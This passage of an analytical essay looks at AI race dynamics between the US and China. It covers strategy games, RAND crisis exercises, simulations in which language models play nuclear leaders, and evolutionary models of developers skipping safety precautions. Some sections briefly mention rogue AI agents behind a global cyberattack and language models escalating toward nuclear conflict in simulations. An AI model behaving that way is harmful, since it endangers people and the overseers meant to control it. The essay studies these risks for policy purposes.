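This is the most direct evidence from the games on whether an AI treaty would hold, but two features of the design make defection more likely. Players are secretly invited to cheat, which draws their attention to an option they might not have considered. They also know that the session is about to end, so they don't need to fear later retaliation from a partner they betray. A real race might also have a last round, but governments wouldn't know when it would come, and that uncertainty encourages restraint in the repeated version of the RAND model.

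The best endings followed years of trust-building and a treaty with strong verification, while agreements drafted in the last minutes tended to collapse. American elections were another obstacle. After a Democratic president lost to a Republican, other players often stopped relying on earlier agreements. The facilitators say that even American players had trouble switching from one party's president to the other's, so the damage from these elections depended partly on who was playing. But any government, whatever its party, has less to offer if its successor may cancel its promises.

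### What firms told governments

Teams playing technology companies spent a lot of time persuading governments, including the one on the other side, that AI safety mattered, but they usually put most of their own research into capabilities. As the game neared its end, they hurried to fill the gaps in safety and tried to get governments to pay for the work. In bargaining terms, they used their better information about the technology to shift the cost onto governments.

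No team in the games delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost every game. Many of the players came from backgrounds where people take such risks seriously, but the incentives of the role outweighed their private beliefs.

However, the incentives were artificial. A team that delayed on the last turn gave up its best chance of winning, while a team that caused a catastrophe faced no penalty beyond hearing the facilitator describe it. Real executives can be sued and their engineers can resign, but their shareholders may want them to hurry, so it isn't obvious whether real stakes would make firms more or less careful. Anthropic's six-week delay in 2026 shows that a frontier developer can choose to wait, though the company delayed training rather than the release of a finished system in the last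 days of a race.

Players on the Chinese government and company teams often sat together and planned as one, without being told to. American companies also aligned with their government, but they asked for concessions, such as resources or lighter regulation in exchange for building autonomous weapons. When they partnered with the government, they often kept the final decision on deployment.

### What the rules decided

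Some of the twelve patterns follow from how the facilitators built or ran the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that governments respond slowly while companies race ahead, but they had designed the game so that this would happen unless governments acted early. They also found that China can nationalise its companies more easily than the United States can, but when an American team tried, the facilitators made it pass extra dice rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. That rule may be realistic, but the result only reflects what the designers already believed.

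The Chinese teams took safety at least as seriously as the American teams and behaved more predictably. But most of their players were European or American, so this shows what educated Westerners think a sensible Chinese government would do and is weak evidence of what the actual government would do. A series of games in China, with Chinese officials playing both sides, would show whether they behave the same way and how they expect the US government to act.

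The facilitators also tried other players in the early, unstructured games. Teams that neither did advanced AI research nor had direct legal power over it could take very few useful actions and tended not to affect the outcome. This is evidence that universities, most middle powers and convening bodies are not independent sources of bargaining power. But the facilitator decided what each action achieved, so an embargo by the Dutch government could matter only as much as the facilitator thought it would. In the structured game, universities appear mainly as places where other players recruit. No player represents Taiwan either, although in about a third of the more recent games China seized its chip factories by force, and losing those chips slowed the American firms but didn't stop them.

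Patterns that players produced against the designers' wishes deserve the most weight. The facilitators wanted people to take catastrophic risk seriously and kept offering them the option to wait, yet no team waited. The defections are weaker evidence because the rules prompted them.

### Advising one president

In RAND's "Day After" exercises, participants act as senior advisers to the US president, and a simulated national security adviser leads them through a crisis. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of such simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners.

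RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on the Two Moonshots scenario covers six runs of the exercise. Participants who believed that the first country to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses, as the race models predict. The exercise also showed that people given the same intelligence reports can disagree about how large the first-mover advantage would be. A government's bargaining position may therefore depend on which advisers it consults.

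Another *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts responded to a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. These participants were closer to real decision-makers than most players of Intelligence Rising, and repeating the scenario reduces any one group's influence on the results.

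In a third scenario, about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants first needed to know who or what was responsible. RAND found that attribution would shape the international response. Any agreement that relies on punishment also depends on attribution. If an American data centre fails and Washington can't tell whether the cause was a Chinese attack, a rogue system or a technician's mistake, it can't know whether China has broken a promise. An incident channel of the kind the two governments announced in 2026 could help if each believes what the other reports.

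Participants advise only one government, so the designers have to write the other side's moves in advance. The exercises therefore show how Americans might respond to a Chinese action, but not how China would reply. They also don't test an adviser's tough recommendations against an opponent who is trying to defeat them.

### Machines as players

Computers can simulate a crisis many more times than officials can. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), two language models play the leaders of nuclear powers, one as the aggressor and the other as the defender. Each turn, both choose a move at the same time from a scale based on the strategist Herman Kahn's 44-step ladder of escalation. Both have access to the full history of the game, which ends when one side wins or after 40 turns.

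Payne compares this structure to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One failure he expects is that both states escalate because each thinks the other will back down. This is closer to Chicken, where a threat to escalate can work if the rival believes it.

Simulations in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* suggest another explanation for escalation by AI players, which is that models escalate because of the goals they are given rather than any disposition of their own. Its players had no specified goals and could describe any move they liked, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. But each of the three cases was run only a few times, and both the goals and the way players chose moves differed from Payne's, so the simulations can't show which difference mattered. A better test would vary one feature at a time and repeat each version often enough to rule out chance.

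Running a simulation a thousand times makes its average result more precise, but it doesn't make the model more like a government. Repeated runs can still help designers find out, before they invite any officials to play, whether a rule of the game alone produces the result.

### How safe conduct spreads

Evolutionary models replace role-players with a population of developers who follow fixed strategies. Higher-earning strategies spread because other developers copy them. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to an AI race. A developer can skip safety precautions to move faster, but doing so risks a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained.

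Suppose 100 developers meet in pairs, and one that cuts corners works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. The faster developer in a pair takes the whole prize, and equally fast developers share it. If we ignore the smaller profits earned along the way and measure the prize per unit of time, a safe developer gets 0.5 against another safe one and nothing against one that cuts corners. The next table gives the payoffs from cutting corners for different risks of disaster.

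| Risk of disaster | Against a safe rival | Against a rival that also cuts corners | What spreads from an even mix | What is better if everyone does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.6 | Cutting corners | Cutting corners |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.3 | Cutting corners | Safety |
| 70% | 0.45 | 0.225 | Cutting corners | Safety |
| 80% | 0.3 | 0.15 | Safety | Safety |

At a risk of 60%, this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 70%, it is a coordination game, because a developer facing a safe rival does better by being safe too. Yet cutting corners spreads unless at least 82% of developers are already safe. Developers would all be better off if everyone were safe when the risk is above 33%, but safety spreads from an even mix of safe and unsafe developers only when the risk is above 78%. Between those two figures, safety needs outside help to spread from an even mix.

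In a 2021 paper, Han and colleagues modelled developers who could punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, though doing so also slowed the punisher. If punishment removes the whole speed advantage, developers no longer gain by cutting corners. But it also stops them from taking risks that are worth taking. With a 20% risk, forcing everyone to be safe reduces each developer's payoff from 0.6 to 0.5. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, and they find that rewards can avoid it. For example, if extra computing power made safe developers as fast as unsafe ones, each would get a payoff of 0.75 against another safe developer, although somebody would have to pay for the computing power.

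A third paper, published in 2022, adds binding commitments. Developers choose whether to sign a safety agreement, and only those who sign and then break it are punished. Suppose developers will race if they can't get a partner to sign. Signing brings them a payoff of 0.5. Refusing brings 0.3 when the risk is 60%, so they sign, but 0.6 when the risk is 20%, so they don't. The agreement restrains them only when restraint is worthwhile, and the regulator doesn't need to know the risk in advance.

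This result is attractive for AI treaties, but it depends on developers knowing the risk themselves and on someone being able to punish a signatory that cheats. In these models, a disaster harms only the developer that causes it. If it also harmed careful rivals, a developer that stayed outside the agreement would put others at risk and have no reason to take that into account.

The simulations assume that players copy successful strategies. This is a reasonable description of how companies learn from a series of product launches, but it fits a single race between two governments badly, because nobody can observe who won and then try again. The simulations are therefore more useful for designing rules for an industry than for predicting whether the US and Chinese governments will restrain themselves.

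### What each side expects of the other

In the race with a shared cost of 20, which was a coordination game, each country would hold back only if it was at least 60% confident that the other would too. Distrust can therefore be self-fulfilling, because a less confident government will race, which gives its rival a reason to race too.

To measure that confidence, pollsters would have to describe an agreement and its inspections, then ask how likely the other country was to comply. They often ask something broader. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries, not including China, whether they trusted various powers to regulate AI effectively. The median share who did was 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. A respondent might doubt that a country will regulate AI well at home but still expect it to keep a treaty,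 especially one with good inspections.

In July 2015, Pew asked Americans who had heard of the new nuclear agreement with Iran how confident they were that Iran's leaders would keep to it. Only about a quarter had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was meeting its main commitments before the United States left the agreement in 2018. Low trust in a rival may therefore be a poor predictor of what the rival will do, though it can still make an agreement hard to ratify.

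Forecasts by people who design agreements are more specific. *AI 2040* is a scenario built around a US-China agreement on AI. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the scenario's writers put the chance of such an agreement at between 3% and 15%, and the chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at 48%. Friedman objects that they confuse a shared interest with a bargain that each side has reason to keep. The estimates come from a few people who favour the agreement, not from a survey.

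Their estimate gives the agreement a 52% chance of surviving ten years, which is below the 60% that a country in the example would need before committing itself irrevocably for that long. But if the risk is the same every year, the agreement has about a 94% chance of surviving any one year. That would be enough even with a shared cost of 13, where the threshold was 92%. A country that can check its rival's conduct and leave after a year therefore needs to trust the rival much less than one that can't, provided that a year of undetected cheating wouldn't decide the race.
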